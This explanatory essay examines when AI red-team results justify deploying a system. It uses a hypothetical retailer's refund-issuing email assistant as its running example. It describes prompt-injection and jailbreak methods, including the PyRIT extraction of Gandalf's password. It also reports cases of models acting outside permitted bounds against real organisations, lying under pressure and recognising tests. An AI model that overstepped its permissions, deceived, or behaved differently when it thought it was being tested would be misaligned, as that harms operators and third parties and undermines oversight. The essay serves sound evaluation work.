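# When Red-Team Results Count as Evidence That an AI System Is Ready for Production

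## Red-team results and the decision to deploy

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. Most attacks are text. A tester might ask a chatbot for help with a fraud, ask again with the key words misspelled so a filter misses them, or hide an instruction in a document the system will later read. According to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, the method differs from a benchmark test, which puts the same fixed prompts to every model. Red teamers write prompts for the system they are testing and adjust their approach when an attack starts to work.

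*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems. The term spread to generative AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

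In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) observes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model and offers the results as evidence that the model is safe enough. The reasoning is that the tests found nothing serious, so the system is ready for production, meaning use by real customers. This inference can be sound, but it depends on unstated premises.

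### The parts of a red-teaming framework

Red-teaming software has four parts: attacks, a connector, a target and a judge. One example is PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) built at Microsoft.

The attacks come either from an attack library, which stores prompts or templates for generating them, or from a second model that writes them during the test. In a PyRIT template, the tester fills a placeholder with a harmful request, which converters can then rewrite in, for example, Morse code, another language or a different tone. Many frameworks include a general-purpose library, which is a starter library until someone adapts it to the system under test. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the target's replies or defences.

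The connector sends each attack to the target and returns the reply. Often it calls a model over the internet, but it may also send an email or plant text on a web page that the model will read. The target can be a bare model or a whole application with its tools and safeguards (measures that prevent or block harmful behaviour, such as refusal training or an input filter). It can also be a stub, which returns canned replies so that engineers can run the test software without a real model. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a person, a rule or another model.

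Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password behind defences that grow stronger over ten levels. They had to write a connector and a judge for the game. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the attacks and refined them during the conversation. At the first level it posed as an ally of the wizard in distress and asked for the secret word with a space between the letters. Gandalf replied "C O C O L O C O", and the judge, also a model, marked this as a success. A rule that searched for the unbroken password would have missed it. PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

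Testers usually summarise a run by its attack success rate, the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. They need to state which they used, because the two rates can differ widely. Ofcom defines the rate over prompts, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates count goals, and a single goal may stand for hundreds of attempts. A run in which the judge recorded no successful attack is a clean result.

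### Finding flaws, comparing systems, supporting a release

What a red-team result has to show depends on how it will be used. If the aim is to find flaws, it has to show very little. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as a type of "existence proof". One harmful reply shows that the behaviour can occur, and engineers can start fixing it without knowing how often it occurs.

Red-team results support a developer's claim that a new filter halved the attack success rate only if the developer counted success the same way before and after, and used a judge whose errors do not differ between the two versions. Ofcom warns that comparing systems is difficult because red teaming is tailored to each exercise, so even two exercises inside one organisation may use different prompts and techniques.

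A release decision requires a prediction. Kaur describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour under conditions that the test did not include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists red teaming among the techniques that can supply evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk, but cautions that red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more bluntly that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low".

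Early practice in generative AI did not separate these uses. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and also called for guidelines on using it to assess whether models were safe and trustworthy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what the term covered in practice, drawing on 104 research papers and six public exercises. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They differed in their purpose, targets, attackers and resources, and in the decisions that followed. In two cases the work lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers elsewhere had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.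 Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour.

All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Because of this, and because accounts of what the developers had repaired were vague, Feffer and colleagues asked whether the practice was "security theater", a display of precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. They feared "approval-stamping", in which people are reassured merely because red teaming took place.

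The critics acknowledged some limits to this charge. They objected to the public use of red teaming as an answer to every safety concern, but accepted that companies may use it well in private. In each of the six cases, red teaming had also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. The cases came from news and company reports and are not a representative sample. A developer who repaired every serious flaw would also have released its system, so a release does not by itself show that the results were ignored. Ofcom cites a counterexample in which OpenAI restricted the release of Voice Engine, which generates synthetic audio, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. The lack of a standard is a more lasting objection. If nobody says beforehand what result would stop a release, an outsider cannot tell whether the result was good enough. A year later,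 Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming.

### From a clean result to readiness

A claim that a system is ready for production should specify five things: a configuration, a use, a set of harms, a rate of harm that the operator will tolerate, and a time period. The deployed configuration is the exact combination of weights, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), settings, safeguards, tools, data and permissions that users will encounter. The harms are part of a threat model, a description of who attacks, with what access and effort, and what harm they seek. Feffer and colleagues include several of these items in their list of questions for red teams to answer before they start, such as the version of the model, the guardrails already in place and the threshold of acceptable risk. Ofcom also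 advises firms to set safety thresholds and to keep the option of cancelling a release.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer wants an AI assistant to read customer emails, answer them, and issue refunds of up to 200 euros. Before launch, the team runs its red-teaming framework's starter library of 500 prompts, made up of 50 base requests in 10 variants each. The judge records no successful attacks. The readiness claim might then be that the assistant will pay a fraudulent refund or disclose another customer's data in fewer than, say, one in a thousand hostile emails. This claim would apply only to the assistant exactly as configured for launch and used for customer email, and only until a review three months later.

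To get from "no success in 500 prompts" to that claim, the retailer needs six premises:

1. The system that the team attacked is the system that customers will meet.
2. The tests covered the harms that matter and the routes by which an attacker could cause them.
3. The attacks were as strong as those that the retailer should expect.
4. The judge caught the attacks that succeeded.
5. The run contained enough independent trials for the tolerated rate.
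6. Nothing relevant changes during the period of the claim.

Kaur derives part of this list from statistics. A test can predict behaviour in deployment only if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent those the system will receive, and the system's robustness extends beyond the prompts in the test. The retailer also has to know that the connector reached the right system, the judge worked, and the system has stayed the same.

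Any of the six can be false while the score remains 0 out of 500. The connector may have pointed at a stub, or at the bare model without its refund tool. The library may consist of requests for weapons recipes and insults, when the likely loss comes from a polite complaint with an instruction buried in the third paragraph. Its prompts are static, so they don't test what happens when a fraudster is refused and writes again. One expert whom Ofcom interviewed similarly said that bad actors may spend hours on a system, which evaluators cannot always do. The ten variants of a base request may all fail for the same reason, in which case the 500 prompts provide less information than 500 independent trials. A month after launch, someone may raise the refund limit or switch to a newer model.

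A judge that reads only the assistant's replies will miss a refund that went through while the reply sounded like a refusal, a failure that arises only in systems that act. A report of no violation is also ambiguous, because the application may have resisted the attack or the red-teaming service may never have exercised the weakness. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore benchmarks the services themselves, with 46 attack scenarios in 10 independently developed applications. An attack that never reached the application or timed out is not evidence of resistance, but it looks like a pass because it is not counted as a successful attack.

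One of the benchmark's scenarios is close to the retailer's situation. The attacker plays a third-party seller who can post a product review and tries to make a buyer's shopping assistant email him the buyer's account and order details. The benchmark's software determines whether the attack succeeded by searching the outgoing mail for actual customer data.

### Why a failure needs fewer premises

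Suppose one of the 500 prompts had worked. The assistant paid 180 euros to someone who had bought nothing, and did so again when the team repeated the attack. The retailer would then know that its assistant is vulnerable to this fraud. That conclusion depends on only two of the six premises, that the team attacked the system customers will use and that the judge was right. Gaps in the tests would not matter, because the team found the flaw in the part it did cover. Weak attacks would make the finding more worrying, if anything. The number of trials would not matter either, because a single reproduced case shows that the fraud is possible. A later change might remove the flaw, but the finding would still be true of the version the team tested.

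A clean result is unreliable if the judge misses successful attacks, and a reported failure is unreliable if the judge raises false alarms. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent's statement that it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak. By the same reasoning, an email from the assistant saying "your refund is on its way" does not establish that a refund was issued, so someone must check the payment records. False alarms can also start with the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. A judge that counts every helpful answer to such a prompt as a successful attack will report failures that harmed no one.

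Kaur expresses this asymmetry mathematically, using the odds that a system is capable of some harmful output at all. If a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies those odds by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. A clean result hardly changes the odds when the behaviour is rare, because a system capable of it would most likely have passed the test too.

However, a readiness claim is usually about how often a harm happens, and a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence about that than a single harmful reply. Kaur compares how far each result should shift belief between two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate, assuming 520 independent prompts. When the higher rate is one per cent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. About five harmful replies would be expected at that rate, so even seeing just one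 would favour the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more strongly. Below a rate of about 1.3 in a thousand, the single harmful reply is stronger evidence. At one in ten thousand, it carries some 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

If the other five premises hold, a clean run can provide useful evidence about frequent, minor faults such as rude replies. It is weakest as evidence about rare faults, and the retailer wants fraudulent refunds to be rare. A fraudster also does not pick his emails at random from a library. Once he finds one that works, he can send it again from new addresses, for up to 200 euros each time, and an average over 500 prompts does not measure that loss. One reproduced false refund is therefore enough reason to hold the launch until the team has repaired the flaw and tested again.

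## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

The first of the retailer's six premises is that the team attacked the system that customers will use. A red-teaming framework sends its 500 prompts to whatever target the connector reaches, and the results page looks the same for every target. The possible targets, from least to most like the live system, are a stub, a public model of the same name, an earlier version of the weights, a release candidate, a staging copy of the application (a full replica that customers cannot reach) and the live system itself.

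### Stubs and unconnected frameworks

If the retailer's engineers write a stub that answers every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," the stub will pass all 500 prompts whether the production model resists every attack or pays a refund to anyone who asks. Because the result is equally probable in both cases, it doesn't change the odds that the production model resists attacks, and shows only that the software runs.

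A failure against this stub also concerns only the software, because the stub never complies and the judge must have raised a false alarm. Engineers can add a second stub that returns a harmful reply to every prompt. This stub is a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, used to check that the test can detect it. If the judge passes that stub too, its verdict on the real assistant can't be trusted.

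A red-team run can accidentally test a stub instead of the real system because of a leftover setting, such as a connector that still points at the test address or returns a canned reply when the real service times out. Even a small doubt about this weakens a clean result considerably. Let *u* be the probability that the run never reached the real system, and *p* the probability that a flawed system would survive a genuine run. A sound system passes either way, while a flawed one passes with probability *u* + (1 − *u*)*p*. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 1/(*u* + (1 − *u*)*p*). If *p* is 5% and *u* is zero, the factor is 20. If *u* is 10%, the factor drops to about 7, and extra prompts cannot raise it above 10 because they reduce *p* but not *u*.

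The retailer can remove most of this doubt in a few minutes. The team can put an invented order number in one prompt and look for it in the assistant's log, then compare the number of prompts it sent with the number of calls the model provider billed. If the assistant paid a refund it should have refused, that would also settle the matter, because a stub that always refuses cannot pay refunds.

### Public models and levels of access

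Testing the public model requires no access to the unfinished assistant, but one model name can cover several systems. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the version developers reach through xAI's programming interface has a fixed system prompt about the safety policy and filters that reject some harmful requests. A developer's own system prompt comes after the fixed one. The model behind a name can also change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

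If the public model passes, the retailer learns about the model's general behavior, such as whether it refuses crude requests for weapons recipes, but not about the refund tool, which the public model does not have. If the public model fails, the assistant may have the same weakness, although the retailer's filter might prevent the same failure. The retailer can also introduce a weakness that the public model never had, for instance by instructing the assistant to settle complaints generously.

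*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of access for outside testers. One gives them an early snapshot without any safety measures, which helps developers understand emerging capabilities but is harder to use and generally does not show everything the model can do. Another gives them a version with some safety measures, such as trained refusals. According to the paper, neither version will represent the safety profile of the production model. A third gives them a pre-release version with safeguards both in the model and around it, which comes closer but may still lack policy enforcement and measures to detect and respond to abuse.

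Only the last type, the deployed system as users experience it, "fully represents" the safety profile in production, but the findings arrive after users have had access. Ahmad and colleagues call the list illustrative. An operator can narrow the gap by assembling and testing the complete production system before opening it to customers. The retailer can do this more easily than OpenAI because it has one application and one mailbox.

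### Earlier checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Developers often test a checkpoint while training continues because a serious evaluation takes time, so the results may describe a model that never ships.

Whether the tested system was the deployed one became a public dispute in December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Readers noticed that o1 scored worse than its preview version on several tests. One of them, Dylan Patel, suspected that OpenAI had compressed the weights too much or shortened the model's thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon answered that some benchmarks had not used the release version. In another thread, he wrote that the preparedness evaluations, OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse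 at following instructions.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi collected these exchanges and objected that OpenAI had presented another model's results as o1's. He asked the company which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later had received no substantive reply. His evidence does not fully support his title, because Roon's remarks concerned the capability tests and thezvi did not know whether the outside red teamers had worked with the final version.

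The capability tests probably underestimate the released model, because a checkpoint that follows instructions badly will look less capable. A low score is therefore too reassuring. Roon's defence was that these evaluations exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do, but an underestimate does the most harm when the tests are used for that certification. The error in refusal tests is harder to predict, because later training can strengthen or weaken refusals.

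Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports how refusals changed between training stages. The company trained a separate "teacher" model for safety, then merged what it had learned with the skills of a more capable teacher. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, raised the safety teacher's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the previous stage, but reduced its compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. During the merger, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. A red team that tested only the safety teacher would therefore have overestimated how often the merged model refused harmful requests.

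Developers now tend to say which version they tested. xAI states that it ran every evaluation in its September 2025 card on a "near-final release checkpoint". This is more useful than saying nothing, but a reader still cannot tell what changed afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. OpenAI judged that version representative, and outsiders would need to compare it with the deployed one to check.

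The Astra card also shows why one label for a whole document is not enough. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests (attacks meant to get past a model's refusals) on the model alone, without the safeguards it uses in production. It ran the deception tests without the standard developer prompt that its products include. It tested the protections for teenagers with them in place, and it simulated coding work with the software and system prompt that its staff use. These choices can all be sensible, but the resulting scores are for different systems.

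An evaluation may not run in the configuration its developers intended. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The misconfigured run had still finished and produced scores, which shows that a completed run can have the wrong setup.

### Safeguards off and safeguards on

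A release candidate is the version that a developer intends to ship unless testing finds a reason not to. "Safeguards off" can mean several things at this stage. OpenAI describes layered safeguards against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that check requests or replies, and detection afterwards. The Astra jailbreak tests removed the outer safeguards but kept the trained refusals, whereas an early snapshot without any safety measures would lack both.

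Testers remove safeguards to learn what would happen if an attacker got past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safety measures. The earlier tests measure dangerous capability, and therefore how much depends on the safeguards, while the later ones measure whether the safeguards work. A model may look safe in the later tests simply because it has little dangerous capability, in which case the result is weak evidence that the same measures would be enough for a more capable successor.

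Bowen and colleagues illustrated the difference with four public models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each correctly answered 70 to 75% of a set of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The capability test alone would not have distinguished the two models. The demonstration is limited because the researchers had no access to versions without safety measures and used harmless-looking questions instead. They also describe their risk thresholds as arbitrary.

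If a model passes with the outer safeguards off, that is evidence that the finished product will resist the same attacks. If those safeguards only block harmful output, adding them will not make a failed attack succeed. A failure with safeguards off shows what the model may do if they fail, but not how often customers should expect it. With safeguards on, a failure is direct evidence against the product. A pass is harder to interpret, because the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped the attack. If one filter stopped all 500 attacks in a test, the product depends heavily on that filter.

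The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind in September 2026. It placed a pre-release version of Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. In the simulations, internet access appeared to have been left available by accident, but other language models simulated every tool and Astra could not reach any outside system. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code on which other programs depend) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The result concerns what the model will attempt when the classifiers do not intervene. Estimating what happens in the public product would require another test with them running.

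OpenAI's own results pointed the other way. In a test of whether a model facing a very hard task goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for Astra. Although both OpenAI's and AISI's tests left out safeguards, their results are not interchangeable, because OpenAI planted two targets close to the assigned task while AISI used a simulated internet.

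A comparison can also mix changes in the model with changes in its safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems under attack, ran 1,810 selected attacks that hid instructions in material an agent would read. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI describes only Astra's checkpoint as "safeguards-enabled", so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

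### How much a configuration change can matter

Developers can substantially change a system's behaviour without changing its weights. The table gives the measured effects of added instructions. OpenAI's confirmation policy specifies when an agent should pause for the user's approval. xAI added an instruction for Grok to answer truthfully, and AISI changed its instructions to state explicitly that the internet was out of bounds.

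| Source | Added instruction | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI | Confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| xAI | Honesty instruction, reasoning on | Dishonest answers under pressure to lie | 47% | 21% |
| xAI | Honesty instruction, reasoning off | Same | 63% | 54% |
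| AISI, reported by OpenAI | Explicit limit on internet access, GPT-6 Astra | Runs with out-of-scope attacks | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 |

The same policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's. A retailer that had measured the benefit on Sol could not assume it would get the same benefit after switching models. Sol's rate is about five and a half times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it.

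The overall rate does not show a difference that matters for refunds. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and in 7.4% with it, while Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data exfiltration, which means disclosing data to someone who should not have it, rose slightly from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise may be chance, but the retailer cannot infer from a lower overall rate that every type of harm became rarer.

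xAI's card contains an awkward inconsistency about its own setup. In one passage the company writes that it implements the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast. In the next it states that its deployed system prompt has no explicit instruction against deception, and advises developers to add one. The second passage is more specific, so 47% is probably the relevant figure for a customer who uses reasoning and adds nothing.

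Changing a model's weights raises the same problem, but less visibly. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless. The Beam results show that such shifts still matter within a large training programme. Reflection AI also found that the same safety training can produce different behaviour in models of different sizes. It trained two sizes of its safety teacher on the same data with the same recipe. In an early version of its tests, the larger model refused harmless requests about 49% less often than the smaller one, but its pass rate on harmful requests was also 3.1% lower.

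Testers can also overlook compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. Reflection AI uses compression to serve Beam. Rounding the weights slightly alters the model's calculations, which may change a borderline refusal even if most answers stay the same. A team that attacked the uncompressed model should therefore test the compressed one before claiming that the result applies to it.

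### Establishing which system answered

The easiest precaution is to pin the model version by requesting a specific dated release instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. The rest of the system can still change, so the retailer should record the whole configuration with every test run, including easily overlooked details such as the reasoning level, the filter thresholds and the version of the application code. If the retailer hosts the model itself, it can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights.

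Before launch, software can compare a record of the tested system's settings with the production settings and stop the release if they differ. Reflection AI took similar precautions with its training runs. It froze the code for each run, built the software package in advance, and tested the final configuration at a smaller scale first.

A record is less useful when a provider runs the model, because the retailer cannot inspect the weights. The retailer can instead check whether answers from the tested and deployed systems could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Requiring identical text would be too strict, since models usually choose words with some randomness, and Reflection AI notes that even the same random seed can give different numbers on different generations of hardware.

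*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares two sets of replies to check whether they come from the same system. The retailer could send 20 ordinary customer emails to both the tested endpoint (the address at which a model receives requests) and the production endpoint, and collect ten replies to each email from each endpoint. For each email, software scores how similar every pair of replies is. It adds the average similarity among the tested replies to the average among the production replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same system, the result should be close to zero.

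To judge whether the two systems are close, the software randomly reassigns the labels "tested" and "production" among the replies to each email and recalculates the score, perhaps 999 times. If the systems were identical, the original score would be higher than all the shuffled ones only about once in a thousand comparisons. If that happens, the retailer should find out what changed before it relies on the old result.

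Ordinary emails are better than attacks for checking whether the production system is the one that was tested. If the tested system never gives way and the production system gives way to 1% of attacks, 100 attacks on the production system have only a 63% chance of producing even one success. Differences in wording can appear in every reply, so they may reveal a change of model sooner. But comparing replies can also pick up changes that don't affect safety, such as a new greeting in the system prompt, and can miss changes that affect only rare requests. It could also miss a different version that the provider uses for only some of the traffic. Matching replies therefore support the configuration record but can't replace it.

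### When an older result still applies

A retailer can't repeat every test after each small change, such as a corrected spelling mistake. An older result can reasonably carry over if the team can identify what changed and explain why the result didn't depend on it. For example, adding a filter that only blocks outgoing emails should not create a new way to send customer data by email, so an earlier test that found no such leak still applies. The retailer must still check that the filter doesn't block legitimate replies. The team can't assume an old result holds after changing the model, rewriting the prompt or adding a tool, because each can change how the assistant responds to the same attack.

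Results about capability carry over more easily than results about refusals. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, it kept its earlier assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risk from Grok 4 because it had found the new model less capable overall at dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. This reasoning is plausible, since a weaker model should usually give an attacker less help. It is better supported for hacking, where xAI ran new tests, than for nuclear and radiological risk, where the model card reports none. The reasoning doesn't extend to refusals, because a weaker model may help more willingly, so xAI tested those again.

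The team should assume that a failure found before an update remains after it until a new test shows otherwise. For example, if the assistant paid a false refund before the retailer edited its prompt, the team should assume it still can. How much to rerun after each update is a question for regression testing, but the retailer needs the old configuration record to know what has changed.

### Models that recognise tests

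A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in deployment, even if every setting matches. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a finding by Needham and colleagues that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance.

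Researchers can measure a model's ability to recognise tests by asking it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute's team shows a model two transcripts and asks which is more likely to come from an evaluation. This tests what the model can recognise when asked, but does not establish whether it recognised the test during the original task, a limitation that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. The usual alternative is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", but this misses recognition that the model never puts into words.

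Reflection AI used the second method on Beam. It compared how often the model mentioned being tested in its safety evaluations with how often it did so on "deployment" prompts. The rates were similar for ordinary single messages, longer conversations and tasks with tools. For jailbreaks, the rate was higher in the evaluations, partly because the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting one. Although Reflection AI calls the comparison set deployment traffic, it built the set from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the finding is that most of the tests looked about as natural to Beam as requests people had sent to another product. Reflection AI also cautions that a model's failure to mention being tested is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

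OpenAI tested Astra under conditions closer to its own traffic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation, had Astra generate a new final turn and simulated the tools. Astra's output expressed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so the two rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI prefers another check, in which a model tried to pick the real record from a pair and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

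In that exercise, Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, so the suspicion did not explain Astra's better score. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

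Researchers still disagree about whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced awareness had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models (those anyone can download) behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised the refusal rate of one such model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. These studies used different models and examined different behaviours, so a retailer cannot take from them a correction factor for its own score.

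Recognizing a test can also distort failures, because a model might act carelessly if it thinks the setting is a toy, as OpenAI acknowledges. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. AISI could not yet determine how much this affected the attacks. It noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds. A model's belief that its environment is simulated is therefore little protection against real harm.

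The retailer can at least avoid obvious clues by placing attacks inside realistic complaints, with plausible names, order histories and spelling mistakes. Its team can then compare the results with those for the same attacks in their original format. If the assistant refuses only the artificial version, the clean result from the starter library doesn't reliably predict how it will handle attacks in customer email. Realistic tests are easier to write here than for extreme risks. AISI points out that some high-stakes tasks may look like evaluations simply because nobody gives such work to a model yet.

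### Staging copies and limited live checks

The live system is the most faithful target, but attacking it costs money and can hurt people who never agreed to take part. A successful attack might trigger real refunds or send a customer's address to a tester, and a planted instruction could affect other customers before anyone removes it. Running thousands of attacks would also use up computing time and staff attention that customers need.

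Testing away from the live product is still dangerous if the test environment can reach the outside world. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Anthropic had disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, according to SecurityBrief UK. It has since tightened internet access and begun redesigning its tests so that containment does not depend on how the model behaves.

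The retailer should run most attacks against a staging copy that uses the production model, prompt, safeguards, tools and permission rules, but with invented customers and a simulated payment service. A pass there is much stronger evidence of readiness than a pass against the bare model, because testers could attack the whole chain from email to refund. A failure is strong reason to hold the launch, unless the team can trace it to something that exists only in staging. The team should also check whether each substitute could hide a failure that would occur in production. If the simulated payment service rejects duplicate refunds and the real one accepts them, the staging tests will miss that fraud.

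A few live checks can then test whether production matches staging. Before opening the mailbox to customers, the retailer can place small orders from its own accounts and try to obtain false refunds on them. It can confirm that the production filter is active, that the payment system enforces the 200-euro limit and that an alert reaches someone who can stop the assistant. The team should cap the total loss outside the model, so that a successful attack on the model cannot raise the cap. Passing these checks confirms that the controls worked in those attempts, but there are too few attempts to estimate how often fraud will succeed. A failure shows a flaw in the system that customers are about to use.

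Reflection AI is trying a more open-ended version with Andon Labs, which tests autonomous AI systems in real settings. Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office, choosing suppliers and setting prices. Andon Labs limits its spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Because these controls can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, the testers count attempts as well as outcomes. The trial is still running, and the testers also plan to turn selected moments into simulations they can replay many times and with other models. The retailer could use the same method on a smaller scale by replacing the customer's details in a suspicious live email, copying the email into staging, and attacking the assistant there as often as needed.

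## What the tests must cover

Suppose the retailer now has a faithful staging copy of its assistant, and all 500 prompts reach it. The second premise, that the prompts cover the harms and routes that matter, has still not been established. It depends on the threat model, so nobody can judge it from the prompts alone.

### From a threat model to a list of tests

A team can build a threat model by working backwards from losses. The retailer's assistant can pay money, look up customer records and write emails, so it could pay a false refund, disclose someone's data or send a dangerous or abusive reply. For each loss, the team asks who would want to cause it and what text that person could get the model to read. A customer can write an email, a third-party seller can write a product description that the assistant retrieves, and a courier can type a note that the tracking tool returns.

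OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends much the same procedure. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It advises teams to list every external input before they start, then try prompt injection on each one. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read. OWASP also advises testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a system that resists the first message may comply by the tenth.

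The table applies this to the retailer, assuming its customers write in English, German and Turkish and sometimes attach photos. Each row is one cell, or combination of values. The last column assumes the starter library contains only single-message English requests for weapons recipes, insults and similar content.

| Harm | Entry route | Attacker's access | Exchange | Language and medium | Who suffers | 500 prompts |
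|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or abusive content | User message | Anyone with an email address | Single-turn | English text | The sender | Reached |
| False refund, through an instruction hidden in a complaint | User message | Customer with an order | Single-turn | English text | The retailer | Missed |
| False refund, after several refusals | User message | Customer with an order | Multi-turn | German text | The retailer | Missed |
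| False refund, through writing in a photo of a "damaged" item | User message | Customer with an order | Single-turn | English, image | The retailer | Missed |
| False refund, through a courier's note | Tool output | Third party who can edit a record | Single-turn | Turkish text | The retailer | Missed |
| Disclosure of customer data, through a product description | Retrieved document | Third party who can edit a record | Single-turn | English text | Another customer | Missed |
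| Dangerous advice about a faulty heater | User message | No attacker | Multi-turn | Turkish text | A customer at particular risk | Missed |
| Justified refund refused | User message | No attacker | Single-turn | German text | The sender | Missed |

All 500 prompts fall in the first row. Rewording a base request ten times leaves it in the same cell, but translating it into German would move it to another.

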